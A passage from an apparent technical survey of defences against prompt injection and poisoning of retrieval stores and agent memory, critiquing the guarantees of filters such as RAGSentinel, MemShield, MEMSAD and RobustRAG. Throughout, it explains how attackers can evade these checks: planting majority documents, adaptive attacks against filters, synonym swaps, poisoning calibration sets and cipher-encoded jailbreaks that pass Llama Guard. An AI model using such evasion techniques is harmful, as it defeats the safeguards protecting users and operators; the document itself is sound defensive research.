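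Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack batches and legitimate batches, and found that its performance depended on which legitimate content the attacks were compared with. It separated attacks from established content perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. When they compared the attacks with legitimate uploads on niche subjects, placed in the same sparsely covered regions of the embedding space, the AUC dropped to 0.46, about the same as guessing. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate traffic, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the niche uploads.

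They read this as evidence that the true distance is close to 0, but as Garland points out, a classifier's accuracy only puts a lower limit on the distance, because a better classifier might have succeeded. Pathak and Sharma also constructed the niche uploads by moving real batches to those positions, so the result depends on how closely genuine niche uploads resemble them. And their filters use embeddings rather than words. In their end-to-end test, ten documents all gave the same made-up code as the correct answer, which any reader would notice. The distance between two identical texts is 0 by definition, so the case of copied wording doesn't depend on measurements like these.

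If the imitation is imperfect, a defender can detect the attacker from a large number of injected texts. Garland cites earlier work showing that when the distance is a small positive number d, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/d² independent samples, so roughly 100 texts for a distance of 0.1. No number of samples is enough at a distance of 0. To detect an attacker this way, a defender must group texts by source, which usually requires provenance.

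### When the argument does not apply

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm decides whether the action is appropriate. They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents act more independently, and two Meta injection classifiers they tested performed close to chance on emails of this kind, but neither the forecast nor the test result is part of the theorem. The title's claim that agents "may always" fall for injections goes further than the proof.

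The argument no longer applies to a pair once something makes its two observations differ. Provenance might do this, provided the attacker can't fake it too. According to a machine-checked proof that Karunanidhi summarises, an attacker who can launder a text through the agent's own summaries defeats any defence that relies on the text's content or derivation history. Some alternatives to provenance need no information about authorship.

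**The defender can check the claim.** Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that the ambiguity disappears if the agent can use a trusted verifier to determine correctly whether an action is appropriate. For the expense limit, a lookup in the finance department's database would do this. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* applies the idea to an agent's stored records, testing them against what happened rather than by how they look or who signed them. For well-known public facts, the model's training can serve as the trusted record. A filter can reject the claim that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain without knowing who wrote it, because no careful author would have reason to write it. But each kind of check covers only some claims, and a company's internal rules are seldom in a model's training data. Checking also makes the defense depend on who can edit the trusted record.

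**The permitted texts form a closed list.** *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes restricting a model's inputs or outputs to a set approved in advance, and notes that this makes the model less useful. A closed list keeps out new wording, but it protects the answer only if every text on it is harmless whenever it appears. If the list includes both a $10,000 notice and a $50,000 notice so that the company can switch between them, the attacker can post the wrong one.

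If an attack needs a feature that genuine text never has, the two distributions don't overlap. For example, an attacker might succeed only with an instruction to send the user's search history to an outside address, which no genuine policy entry contains. The distance is then 1, the lower bound is 0, and a filter could in principle make neither error. Most injection detectors rely on this assumption. It's plausible for a store of reference documents, but less so for agents whose job is to carry out emailed requests, because genuine messages also contain instructions.

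Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, make the best case that attacks must have such a feature. They argue that a planted passage that has to overrule nine genuine ones must influence the answer far more than an ordinary passage does. They estimate this influence from attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each word when processing another. Their defence removes passages that receive an unusually large share of attention from the answer. It improved accuracy by up to about 20% over earlier defences, but attacks they designed to hide this unusual attention succeeded up to 35% of the time.

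Their approach explicitly assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the retrieved passages, and that the genuine passages agree on the correct answer, with at least two supporting it. The second assumption excludes lone genuine updates. If the finance department has just raised the limit and nine older entries still give $10,000, the new entry, like a planted one, has to outweigh the other nine, and it will presumably draw the same unusual attention. The method is therefore better suited to settled questions that many sources answer than to facts that change.

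A system can also look at how people use the store. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that runs at retrieval time and flags recently added clusters of documents that hardly any query except the target retrieves. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector relies on query logs and timestamps, which a filter that sees one text and one query doesn't have. It makes attacks harder but doesn't certify robustness. Pathak and Sharma point out that attackers could aim at popular queries, add documents slowly, or send fake queries to simulate interest.

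### Texts that differ but that a filter cannot tell apart

Even when a distinguishing feature exists, the filter has to compute it. Several proofs that people cite against content filters concern this computational problem and are easy to confuse with the case of identical text.

Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. So if a censor wants to allow only text describing programs that behave acceptably, no algorithm gets every case right. They acknowledge that the result doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have bounded inputs and limited memory. The theorem also has little to do with the expense limit, because the entry isn't a program and its meaning is clear.

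Their other theorem is closer to the paired case. It concerns a model that can encode its output on request and a user who may know how to decode it. Any harmless-looking output could then be an encoding of a harmful one, so a censor that forbids harmful text in every encoding must permit either every output or none. As in the paired case, the same string is acceptable in one situation and harmful in another, and the censor cannot see what differs. But the theorem covers only a model's outputs, and the paper says explicitly that it gives no such result for inputs.

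Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite string, an error-free guard on its outputs exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. An algorithm can check for phrases on a banned list, but the falsity of arithmetic statements is undecidable, so every guard meant to block false ones gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem gives no lower bound on the average error, so it can't be used to estimate how often a guard errs in practice.

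For outputs up to a fixed length, an error-free guard always exists, because the forbidden strings are finite in number and the guard could look them up. The same would hold for retrieved passages of limited length if the forbidden ones formed a fixed set. But no set of strings corresponds to "entries that an attacker planted", since the $50,000 notice would belong in it on some days and not on others. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly. In the example, a payment system that refuses to pay more than $10,000 without approval would stop the invoice regardless of what the agent's memory contains, though it would need its own reliable source for the current limit.

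No filter can distinguish identical texts, but the cryptographic results apply only to fast filters. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) explains how to make a harmful prompt look innocent. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices. The attacker hides an instruction in a time-lock puzzle that looks like random data, and uses the puzzle in place of those choices. The result reads like an innocent prompt. A specially constructed model can recover the puzzle from the prompt, solve it and follow the instruction, but a filter much faster than the model can't detect that there is a puzzle. A filter with enough computing time could also recover and solve the puzzle.

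The earlier version of the paper also contains two variants that hold against any filter running in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses a public key associated with the model, and the filter also knows that key. Both require a model built to cooperate with attackers, which Ball and colleagues concede may be uncommon.

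They also ran a small practical test with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, let through 34% of them as written and 88% after they were encoded with a simple letter-shifting cipher. The encoded prompts differ from innocent ones, and a filter that tried every shift could decode them. Decoding would not help with the $50,000 notice, because nothing is hidden in it. The problem in the paired case remains even if the filter is far more powerful than the model it protects.

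Language models process a developer's trusted instructions and untrusted text through the same internal representations. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) ask how accurately anyone could tell from those representations which text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is now the distance between the two distributions of internal states. This is the population bound with the two errors averaged instead of added. A distance of 0.6 would mean an error rate of at least 20%.

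The error is above zero whenever the two distributions overlap. The overlap is easy to show for single words, because the same word has the same initial representation wherever it comes from. For the later layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume it. They measured the similarity of internal states in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, but their statistic doesn't show whether the distributions overlap in the sense the theorem needs. Even an error above zero could be very small. Pant and colleagues exclude designs that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction, for example with a tag on every word that users can't alter.

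Such a tag could stop a model from mistaking a retrieved document for an instruction from its developer. It wouldn't show which notice about the expense limit is genuine, because the genuine notice and the planted one are both retrieved documents and would carry the same tag. The tag could separate them only if it recorded who wrote each document, or at least which channel it arrived on.

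## Content filters that come with a guarantee

Several published defences that filter text largely by its content come with theorems. These theorems either assume that injected texts stand out in some measurable way or bound false alarms instead of successful attacks, so the defences are not counterexamples to the argument from identical text.

### How RAGSentinel scores retrieved texts

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that sits between the retriever and the model and needs no examples of attacks. The filter uses a second encoder, chosen separately from the model that answers. The idea is that a false claim changes this encoder's internal state in a way the attacker can't remove by rewording the text.

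The encoder processes the question alone, then with each of the k retrieved texts in turn (ten by default). Each time, the filter records the hidden state, which is the list of numbers in the encoder's last layer at the end of the prompt. The effect of text i is the shift δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀, where h₀ is the hidden state for the question alone and hᵢ is the hidden state for the question with text i.

The filter drops the dimensions that barely respond to any of the texts and shortens unusually long shifts, so that no single text can dominate the average. It then subtracts the average shift from each one:

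zᵢ = δᵢ − (1/k) Σ δⱼ

All ten texts are about the same subject, so their shifts have a large part in common. Subtracting this shared topic direction leaves the residual zᵢ, which should mostly reflect what each text claims.

The filter finds the majority view by computing the geometric median of the residuals, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. One extreme value can move an ordinary average a long way, but the geometric median stays near the majority as long as more than half of the points lie close together. The filter then scores each text with a weighted average of two cosine distances (1 minus the cosine), the residual's distance from the geometric median and its mean distance from its four nearest neighbours. The score includes the neighbours because a text can point in roughly the majority direction without closely resembling any other text.

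The last step sets a filtering radius. If R is the fifth-lowest of the ten scores, the radius is

(1 + 1/(1 + σ)) R

where σ measures the spread of the scores relative to their median. The radius is close to 2R when the scores are bunched together and shrinks towards R when they are spread out. The filter discards every text outside the radius and passes on at most five of the others, those with the lowest scores. At least half of the retrieved texts therefore never reach the model, even when there is no attack.

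### What the recovery theorem assumes

Quan and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the filter passes on exactly five texts, all of them genuine. The theorem assumes that the attacker wrote fewer than half of the retrieved texts (an honest majority), that the residuals of the genuine texts point in similar directions and don't average to zero, and that every injected residual is at least a fixed cosine distance from every genuine one. It also has requirements on how wide the margins are.

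An attacker can influence all three. The honest majority depends on how many texts the attacker plants and how well they rank. Pathak and Sharma filled all ten retrieval slots for a target query with ten documents, and the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the store. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) planted three texts per question in a system that retrieves five. The planted texts formed a majority for 52.9% of questions when they went straight into the final shortlist, and for 19.9% when they first had to get through a keyword search of the whole collection. The filter can't determine from the texts whether most of them are honest, so something outside the filter has to establish that.

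The separation assumption is about text that the attacker writes. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold for every false text and describe it as the regime in which the filter should succeed. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker whose text lands among the genuine residuals. An operator can't check whether the assumption holds for a given query, because that would require knowing which texts are injected.

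An attacker can influence the agreement among genuine texts because injected texts change the average. The residuals add up to zero by construction, so those of the genuine texts have a non-zero average only if the residuals of the injected texts offset them. When there is no attack, the genuine texts' residuals average exactly zero and the assumption fails. This doesn't harm security, but it means the theorem gives no assurance about ordinary operation.

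The condition is hard to meet when there is an attack. Suppose one of ten texts is injected. Let g be the distance from its residual to the average of the genuine residuals, and let D be the largest distance between any two genuine residuals. The genuine average has length g/10, and the theorem requires this to exceed 10/8 × D. So g must be more than 12.5 times D, and the theorem's other requirements only make this bound stricter.

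Real search results are rarely that uniform. One of the paper's worked examples asks at what age people can withdraw money from a retirement account. Two genuine pages, which list questions without answering them, score 1.95 and 1.92, while one of the two planted texts scores 1.84. The theorem's conditions imply that every planted text scores higher than every genuine one, so they can't hold here. The filter still passed on five genuine texts, but the theorem doesn't explain why. (Some scores in the worked examples are as high as 3.96, although a weighted average of cosine distances can't exceed 2, so the code must have differed somewhat from the published formula.)

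### How well RAGSentinel works in tests

The filter does better in practice than these conditions suggest. Quan and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from each of three standard sets, with one injected text among the ten retrieved. With the model Mistral-7B, the filter cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS MARCO. Across three models and three kinds of attack, the success rate with the filter never exceeded 11%.

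The paper calls the loss of accuracy without an attack negligible, which is fair for some models but not for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 71%, from 76% to 61% and from 86% to 72%. Protection also weakens well before the attacker reaches a majority, as these averages over the three question sets show:

| Injected texts among ten | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 6% |
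| 2 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 4 | 44% | 36% |

Genuine texts are still the majority when four texts are injected, so some other condition of the theorem must be failing. Quan and colleagues also tried subtracting the average of only the genuine texts, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which texts were genuine. Attacks with four injected texts still succeeded 33% of the time.

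They also tested three adaptive attacks in which the attacker knows every step of the filter. For each question, the attacker generates 50 candidate texts, runs a copy of the filter on them and plants the one most likely to pass. In one version, the attacker picks the candidate whose residual lies closest to the geometric median of the genuine texts. These attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time, compared with 4% to 9% for the ordinary attack. On MS MARCO they reached 7% to 11%, whereas the defence by Xiang and colleagues held them to 3% or 4%.

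The attackers had no access to the defender's encoder and couldn't see which texts the filter removed. They used a public encoder, BGE-M3, as a stand-in, but BGE-M3 is also RAGSentinel's default. If the defence ran with its default, both sides used the same encoder, and the test was harder for the defence than the paper describes.

The test was still fairly weak. Each attack targeted one component of the filter, and none minimised the final score, even though an attacker with the right encoder could compute it. Choosing among 50 ready-made texts is also a much weaker search than one with the large budgets Nasr and colleagues recommend. Quan and colleagues list an attacker who can query the encoder directly as an open problem.

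### When the odd text out is true

Suppose the system retrieves ten entries about the expense limit. Nine old ones give $10,000 and a new one gives $50,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the nine old entries all have the same shift a, and let the new one have the shift b. The average is (9a + b)/10, so the residuals are

old entries: (a − b)/10
new entry: 9(b − a)/10

The new entry's residual points in exactly the opposite direction from the nine old ones. The geometric median coincides with the old residuals, so they score 0, while the new entry scores 2, the maximum. The radius is 0, so the filter removes the new entry and passes along five of the old ones.

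This happens no matter how small the difference between a and b is, because cosine distance ignores length. In this idealised case, even an entry that differed from the others only in its wording would score 2. Real entries vary, so the outcome is less clear-cut, but the filter still favours whatever most entries have in common.

If an attacker planted the new entry, all the conditions of the theorem hold and the filter is certain to remove it. The calculation is the same if the finance department wrote the entry, so the filter is also certain to block the genuine update, as the paired-case theorem implies.

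In this example, the filter keeps the new limit only when the entries that give it outnumber the old ones. With six new entries and four old ones, it removes the old limit. That may be acceptable for a change that many documents repeat over the following months. But if an attacker takes six of the ten slots, the filter discards all the genuine text and gives the model only injected text. The company could help a real update get through by deleting the old entries, but somebody would first have to know that the update was real.

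Li and colleagues treat agreement as a warning sign instead. Their filter, CoordGuard, removes a group of retrieved passages if they are unusually similar to one another and to the query. On questions for which the system retrieved at least one planted text, the filter cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. It also cut accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 19.2%. In 80% of the clean questions where the filter did damage, the answer came from a single source whose passages formed the group it removed.

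Both filters can remove genuine news of the new limit, since neither bases its decision on whether the limit has changed. RAGSentinel tends to remove a lone notice, while CoordGuard, which only removes groups, is more likely to remove three similar ones.

### What conformal calibration bounds

Li and colleagues also offer a gentler version of CoordGuard that acts only on unusually high scores, with a threshold set by conformal calibration. This method turns any suspicion score into a test with a guaranteed rate of false alarms. The operator collects N retrievals known to be clean and computes their scores A₁ … A_N. For a new query with score A, the operator computes

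p = (1 + number of j with Aⱼ ≥ A) / (N + 1)

and the filter acts if p ≤ α, where α is the rate of false alarms the operator will tolerate.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if the new retrieval is clean, every ordering of the N + 1 retrievals is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it falls in the top fraction α is at most α. This holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of detector.

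With 500 clean retrievals and α = 0.10, the filter acts when at most 49 of the calibration scores are as high as the new one. In the tests it acted on 9.6% of clean queries and 51% of attacked ones, and 32.5% of attacks succeeded. The theorem accounts for the 9.6% but gives no bound on attacks, so the 51% is only a measurement, and a different attack could lower it.

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, apply the method to agent memory. Their system retrieves four entries per query and decides whether to flag the whole batch. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability that each entry is malicious, and the highest of the four is the batch's score. With a threshold calibrated on N clean batches,

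Pr(score > threshold | clean batch) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

For α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is about 0.082.

Meeting this bound is weak evidence of security, as one of their failed configurations shows. When Mistral-7B was the judge, it gave even clean entries probabilities close to 1. Calibration raised the threshold to 1.0, so the judge never flagged anything and satisfied the bound while catching no attacks.

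The bound also covers only the judge. Before the judge runs, another detector flags batches whose entries share a writer, arrived close together or carry the same context tag. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores, so it adds roughly another 5% of false alarms, and the two stages together could flag about 13% of clean batches. In the workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das describe the combined system as staying within the 0.082 (8.2%) bound, but the measured average in the slides is 9.6%. The false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in 23 of 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset.

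The 0.082 is an average over clean batches like those in the calibration set, so it could be that low even if every genuine rule change were lost, provided such changes were rare. If the finance department rewrites five policies in one afternoon, the new entries have the same writer and nearly identical timestamps, so they look like a coordinated attack to the detector that runs first. If the company had never done this before, its calibration set would contain no such batches, and the exchangeability assumption would fail.

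An attacker can make the judge useless without violating the bound. The bound doesn't cover injected batches, so an attacker can write entries that the judge rates as harmless. An attacker could also plant high-scoring batches in the calibration set. With 30 batches and α = 0.05, the threshold is at or next to the highest calibration score, so one or two planted batches could determine it. The higher threshold would reduce both false alarms and detections.

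Most of MemShield's success comes from provenance. The judge alone caught 38% of attacks on average, while the detector based on writers, times and context tags caught 99%. When attackers varied all three, the full system's detection rate fell to 47%. A single planted entry, such as one giving the limit as $50,000, is outside the system's scope because there is nothing to compare it with.

### A detection guarantee for agent memory

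Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, gives a guarantee about attacks themselves, for memories that receive a steady stream of new entries. The filter checks each entry before storing it. It keeps a rolling history of recent queries and computes the entry's highest cosine similarity to any of them. (The deployed version averages this with the mean similarity.) It rejects the entry if the score exceeds

μ̂ + κσ̂

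where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known genuine entries, and κ is 2 in the main tests. The reasoning is that an injected text must be close to the target query for the agent to retrieve it, and this closeness gives it away.

Gowda proves that, for the version based on highest similarity, any small continuous change to an entry's embedding that lowers the alarm score also lowers its similarity to the closest query. An attacker therefore can't reduce the risk of detection without losing retrieval rank. But the agent in the tests retrieves five entries, so an injected entry can lose some similarity and still be retrieved. Its similarity only has to fall between the level needed for retrieval and the alarm threshold.

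Gowda's lemma guarantees that the filter will detect an injected entry if its similarity to the target query exceeds s̄ by more than κσ̂ + η, where s̄ is the highest similarity among a reference set of genuine entries and η is the error in the estimated threshold. The lemma doesn't apply to a copy of the genuine expense rule with one digit changed, because the copy is about as similar to the query as the original, so the gap between its similarity and s̄ is near zero. A genuine notice that repeats the wording of a common question could have a large gap, and the filter would treat it as an attack.

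The proof also requires s̄ to be about as high as the alarm threshold, a condition missing from the lemma. This condition fails for questions on which the store holds little. Suppose genuine entries typically score 0.90, because each closely matches some past query, and σ̂ is 0.02. The alarm threshold is then 0.94. For the target question, the closest genuine entry has a similarity of only 0.20, and the attacker plants a text with a similarity of 0.70 to that question and less to every other. The gap of 0.50 is far larger than the lemma requires, but the planted text scores 0.70 and does not set off the alarm. Attackers who choose their own target questions can look for ones that the store barely covers.

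One of Gowda's results is hard to reconcile with the lemma. Replacing about four or five words per entry with synonyms let 80% to 100% of injected entries past the filter with no loss of retrieval. For the MINJA attack, Gowda reports that the condition that guarantees detection still held after the substitutions, with a gap of 0.13 where 0.08 was enough, yet 80% of the entries got through. The 0.13 may be an average, with smaller gaps for some entries, but if it applied to the entries that escaped, the lemma is wrong for them.

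The guarantee also depends on two distributions. To bound η, Gowda treats the scores of genuine entries as independent draws from a normal distribution. The proof also requires the victim's question to be in the query history and not to be unusual there. Gowda notes that a colluding user who sends crafted queries breaks this assumption, so the certificate no longer holds. Since the history drops its oldest queries first, such a user might only need to send enough queries to push the victim's question out.

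In the main tests the filter raised no false alarms, but it caught only 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of those from another attack, InjecMEM. It caught none from a third, AgentPoison, until Gowda calibrated it on queries containing that attack's trigger phrase, and then it caught them all. The only single defence that caught every attack was a watermark, a form of provenance in which the system adds a statistical pattern to legitimate entries when it writes them. Gowda warns that the watermark fails silently when the agent stores entries automatically, bypassing the controlled writing step.

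## Guarantees that rest on a limit to the number of injected texts

Some defences assume that at most k′ of the k retrieved texts are injected, a limit called a count bound. They combine the texts so that no k′ of them can determine the answer, whatever they contain, and they don't try to recognise which texts are injected. Their robustness certificates hold against an attacker who knows the defence and writes the worst possible text, but only while the count bound holds.

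### Answering from each passage separately

The approach began with RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary system that retrieves ten passages puts them all into one prompt, where a single injected passage can control the whole response. RobustRAG asks the model to answer the question ten times, each time from a different passage, and then combines the answers. An injected passage can corrupt only the one answer based on it.

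For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG combines the answers by voting. An attacker who injects k′ passages pushes the k′ lowest-ranked genuine passages out of the top k but can't change the votes of the other k − k′. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than k′ among the remaining genuine votes. Suppose one of ten entries about the expense limit is injected, and seven of the nine genuine ones give $10,000 while two give an outdated $5,000. The lead is five, so the system answers $10,000 regardless of what the injected entry contains.

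Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold and has the model write a reply from those alone. Since k′ injected passages can raise a keyword's count by at most k′, the attacker controls only keywords that are k′ or less below the threshold. The certification procedure tries every combination of these keywords and records the worst reply. If there are more than 15, it counts the question as uncertified.

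Another version works one word at a time. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives when reading each passage separately. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so k′ injected passages can narrow the gap between two words' totals by at most k′.

Xiang and colleagues tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, on 100 questions from each set, with one injected passage among ten:

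| Questions | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 53–62% | 26–36% |

A certified accuracy of 38% means that for 38 of the 100 questions, no single injected passage can make the answer wrong. A system without the defence has a certified accuracy of zero. The attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the certified figures are much more pessimistic than the measured ones. With five injected passages among ten, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA falls to zero.

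The keyword procedure, as printed, considers only words from the genuine answers, so it misses cases where a word that occurs only in an injected answer meets the threshold and is kept. By default the threshold is a fifth of the number of passages that yield an answer, up to a maximum of three. If four genuine passages and one injected passage yield answers, the threshold is 1, and a word that occurs only in the injected answer meets it. The certified figures for this version are therefore sound only if the code treats such questions as uncertified.

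Certification also needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. It can therefore be used to evaluate the defence on a test set, but not to guarantee a particular reply in use. A live system can still use the voting argument as a weaker check. Removing k′ injected votes and restoring the k′ genuine votes they displaced changes the winner's lead by at most 2k′. If the lead is larger than that, the attack didn't change the answer, although it may still be wrong for other reasons.

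Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that RobustRAG relies too heavily on the retriever to find many genuine passages that can each answer the question alone. A question about the expense limit for a particular grade of employee might need two entries, one listing the grades and one the limits, and neither would produce the right vote alone. Xiang and colleagues can put several passages in each group. Groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of ordinary accuracy, but they reduce the number of votes from ten to four, and certified accuracy falls.

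### Contradictions and search rank

Voting on keywords discards most of what the passages contain, which hurts longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and passes that set to the language model. For up to 20 documents, it can check every subset (about a million at most) in milliseconds.

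If the contradiction model makes no mistakes and fewer than half the documents are injected, selecting the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other returns exactly the genuine ones. The genuine documents all agree with one another and contradict every injected one, so no consistent set can contain both kinds, and the genuine set is larger. This argument assumes that genuine documents never contradict each other, but an old notice of a $10,000 limit contradicts a new notice of a $50,000 limit, even if the finance department wrote both.

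The theorem for an imperfect model requires that at most a fifth of the documents be injected and limits two of the model's error rates. With ten documents, two of them injected, the model must report a false contradiction for fewer than 6.25% of pairs of genuine answers. This limit gets tighter if the model also misses real contradictions, and would fall to 0.75% if it missed 30% of those between genuine and injected answers. The model that Shen and colleagues use has an error rate of about 9% overall on an ordinary test and about 30% on a deliberately hard one. Neither test measures exactly the errors in the theorem, but the results give little reason to think that the model meets the conditions.

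The conditions also become harder to meet as the number of documents grows, because the permitted rate of false contradictions is inversely proportional to the number of genuine documents. Any fixed model that sometimes reports false contradictions will eventually break the condition. Yet the chance of selecting an injected document is guaranteed to become vanishingly small only when the number of documents is "large enough", and the theorem gives no probability for ten documents.

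In tests with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, an injected instruction in the top-ranked document cut accuracy from 66.0% to 59.6% with the defence and from 66.6% to 31.2% without it. These figures were measured against one form of attack and are not certified.

Shen and colleagues also use search rank, reasoning that web search engines have been refined for two decades to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. When two consistent sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. For 50 documents, it instead draws 20 random pairs, and each document's chance of selection is 10% lower than that of the one ranked just above it. The top document appears in about 19% of pairs and the last in about 0.1%, so a malicious document in last place is rarely drawn. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 72% both without an attack and with an attack in last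 place, but 54% with an attack in first place.

Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it. Using rank is reasonable for some systems, and ignoring it is reasonable for others. A web search engine's ranking reflects information about the source, such as links from established sites. In a company's own document store, rank is usually just similarity to the query, so an attacker can raise a text's rank by copying the wording of the expected question.

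### Bounds on fragments and on embeddings

RAGPart, one of the two defences that Pathmanathan and colleagues propose, aims to stop a few added words from bringing an irrelevant document into the search results. It divides each document into N fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in every combination of k fragments. Each combination gives a list of search results, and the system keeps the documents that appear on the most lists.

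The analysis assumes that one poisoned fragment in a combination does no harm and that two or more do. Five fragments combined three at a time give ten combinations. If two fragments are poisoned, three combinations contain both, which is less than half, so the document stays out. If three fragments are poisoned, seven combinations contain at least two of them and the condition fails. The assumption about single fragments is plausible, since averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment, but Pathmanathan and colleagues don't prove it.

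This defence does not cover a planted expense notice, because the whole notice is about the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can stop such a document, because a retriever measures only a text's relevance.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far injected texts can move an embedding. The system retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 combinations of three. It represents each combination by the embeddings of its texts and finds the combination at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the combinations. It then gives the model a weighted average of the embeddings in that central combination. The method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of injected text. If one of the eight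 texts is injected, 35 combinations meet this condition, which is enough, but if two are injected, only 20 do, which is too few.

The theorem limits the angle between the embeddings selected with and without the attack. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under the PoisonedRAG attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Such a limit constrains the answer very little, because notices giving $10,000 and $50,000 can have almost identical embeddings. An attacker may therefore be able to change the answer without moving the embedding much. The headline results, an attack success rate of 1% with 71% accuracy, are measurements and don't follow from the theorem.

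Some of the reported limits also do not meet the method's own condition. Tan and colleagues give figures for 20 retrieved texts, of which four (20%) are injected. Of the 1,140 possible combinations of three texts, 560 contain no injected text, which is slightly less than half. The share is lower for combinations of four or five.

They describe the method as independent of any geometric separation between clean and injected texts, but they assume such a separation in an appendix, where every combination with an injected text must lie outside the ball that holds most of the clean ones. They add that without this gap, no method based on geometry could guarantee a clean selection. Quan and colleagues need a similar assumption for RAGSentinel. A majority of clean combinations is not enough here, because the guarantee also depends on the attacker's wording.

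### SMSR's sampling certificate

The sampling part of SMSR comes closest to a certificate based only on a count. For each run, the system draws k entries at random from a pool of the m most similar signed entries, and the most common verdict across runs decides the answer. Every entry in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, so clever wording can get an entry into the pool but can't raise its chance of being drawn from it.

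Sharma computes the certificate in two steps. If t of the m entries in the pool are injected, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With 20 entries in the pool, five in each sample and one injected, this is 15/20 = 0.75. In the worst case, the model gives the false answer every time the injected entry is in the sample. The attacker then wins a majority of five runs if at least three samples contain the entry. The probability of exactly three is 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² = 0.088, of exactly four 0.015 and of all five 0.001, so δ is 0.104. The bound rises quickly with the number of injected entries:

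| Injected entries among 20 | Chance that a sample is clean | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.684 |

More runs lower the bound only while most samples are clean. With one injected entry, the bound falls to 0.071 for seven runs and 0.034 for eleven. With three injected entries, most samples contain at least one on average, so the bound rises from 0.684 to 0.712 for seven runs.

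A larger pool lowers the bound in every case. Sharma's rule of thumb for keeping the bound below 0.10 is about 19 entries in the pool for each injected one. Sharma also states that with five or more injected entries the bound stays near 1 regardless of pool size, but this contradicts the formula, which gives 0.095 for five injected entries among 95.

Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 10.9%) with one planted entry in a store with 20 genuine ones, which fits the bound of 10.4%. When the attacker could only talk to the agent, and the agent wrote the false entry itself, the success rate was 5.3%.

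The defence can lose the correct answer when only one genuine entry holds it. In a pool of 20, that entry also has a 25% chance of being in each sample, so it appears in a majority of five runs only 10.4% of the time. Sharma reports that 85% of ordinary questions were answered correctly with the full defence, compared with 90% without it. Each configuration seems to have been tested on 20 questions, so the difference would be a single question. The main test store also had only ten genuine entries, so each one would appear in half the samples. The high score suggests that most of the questions didn't depend on one entry, and Sharma doesn't report accuracy on ordinary questions for the larger store.

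### Where the proof and the algorithm differ

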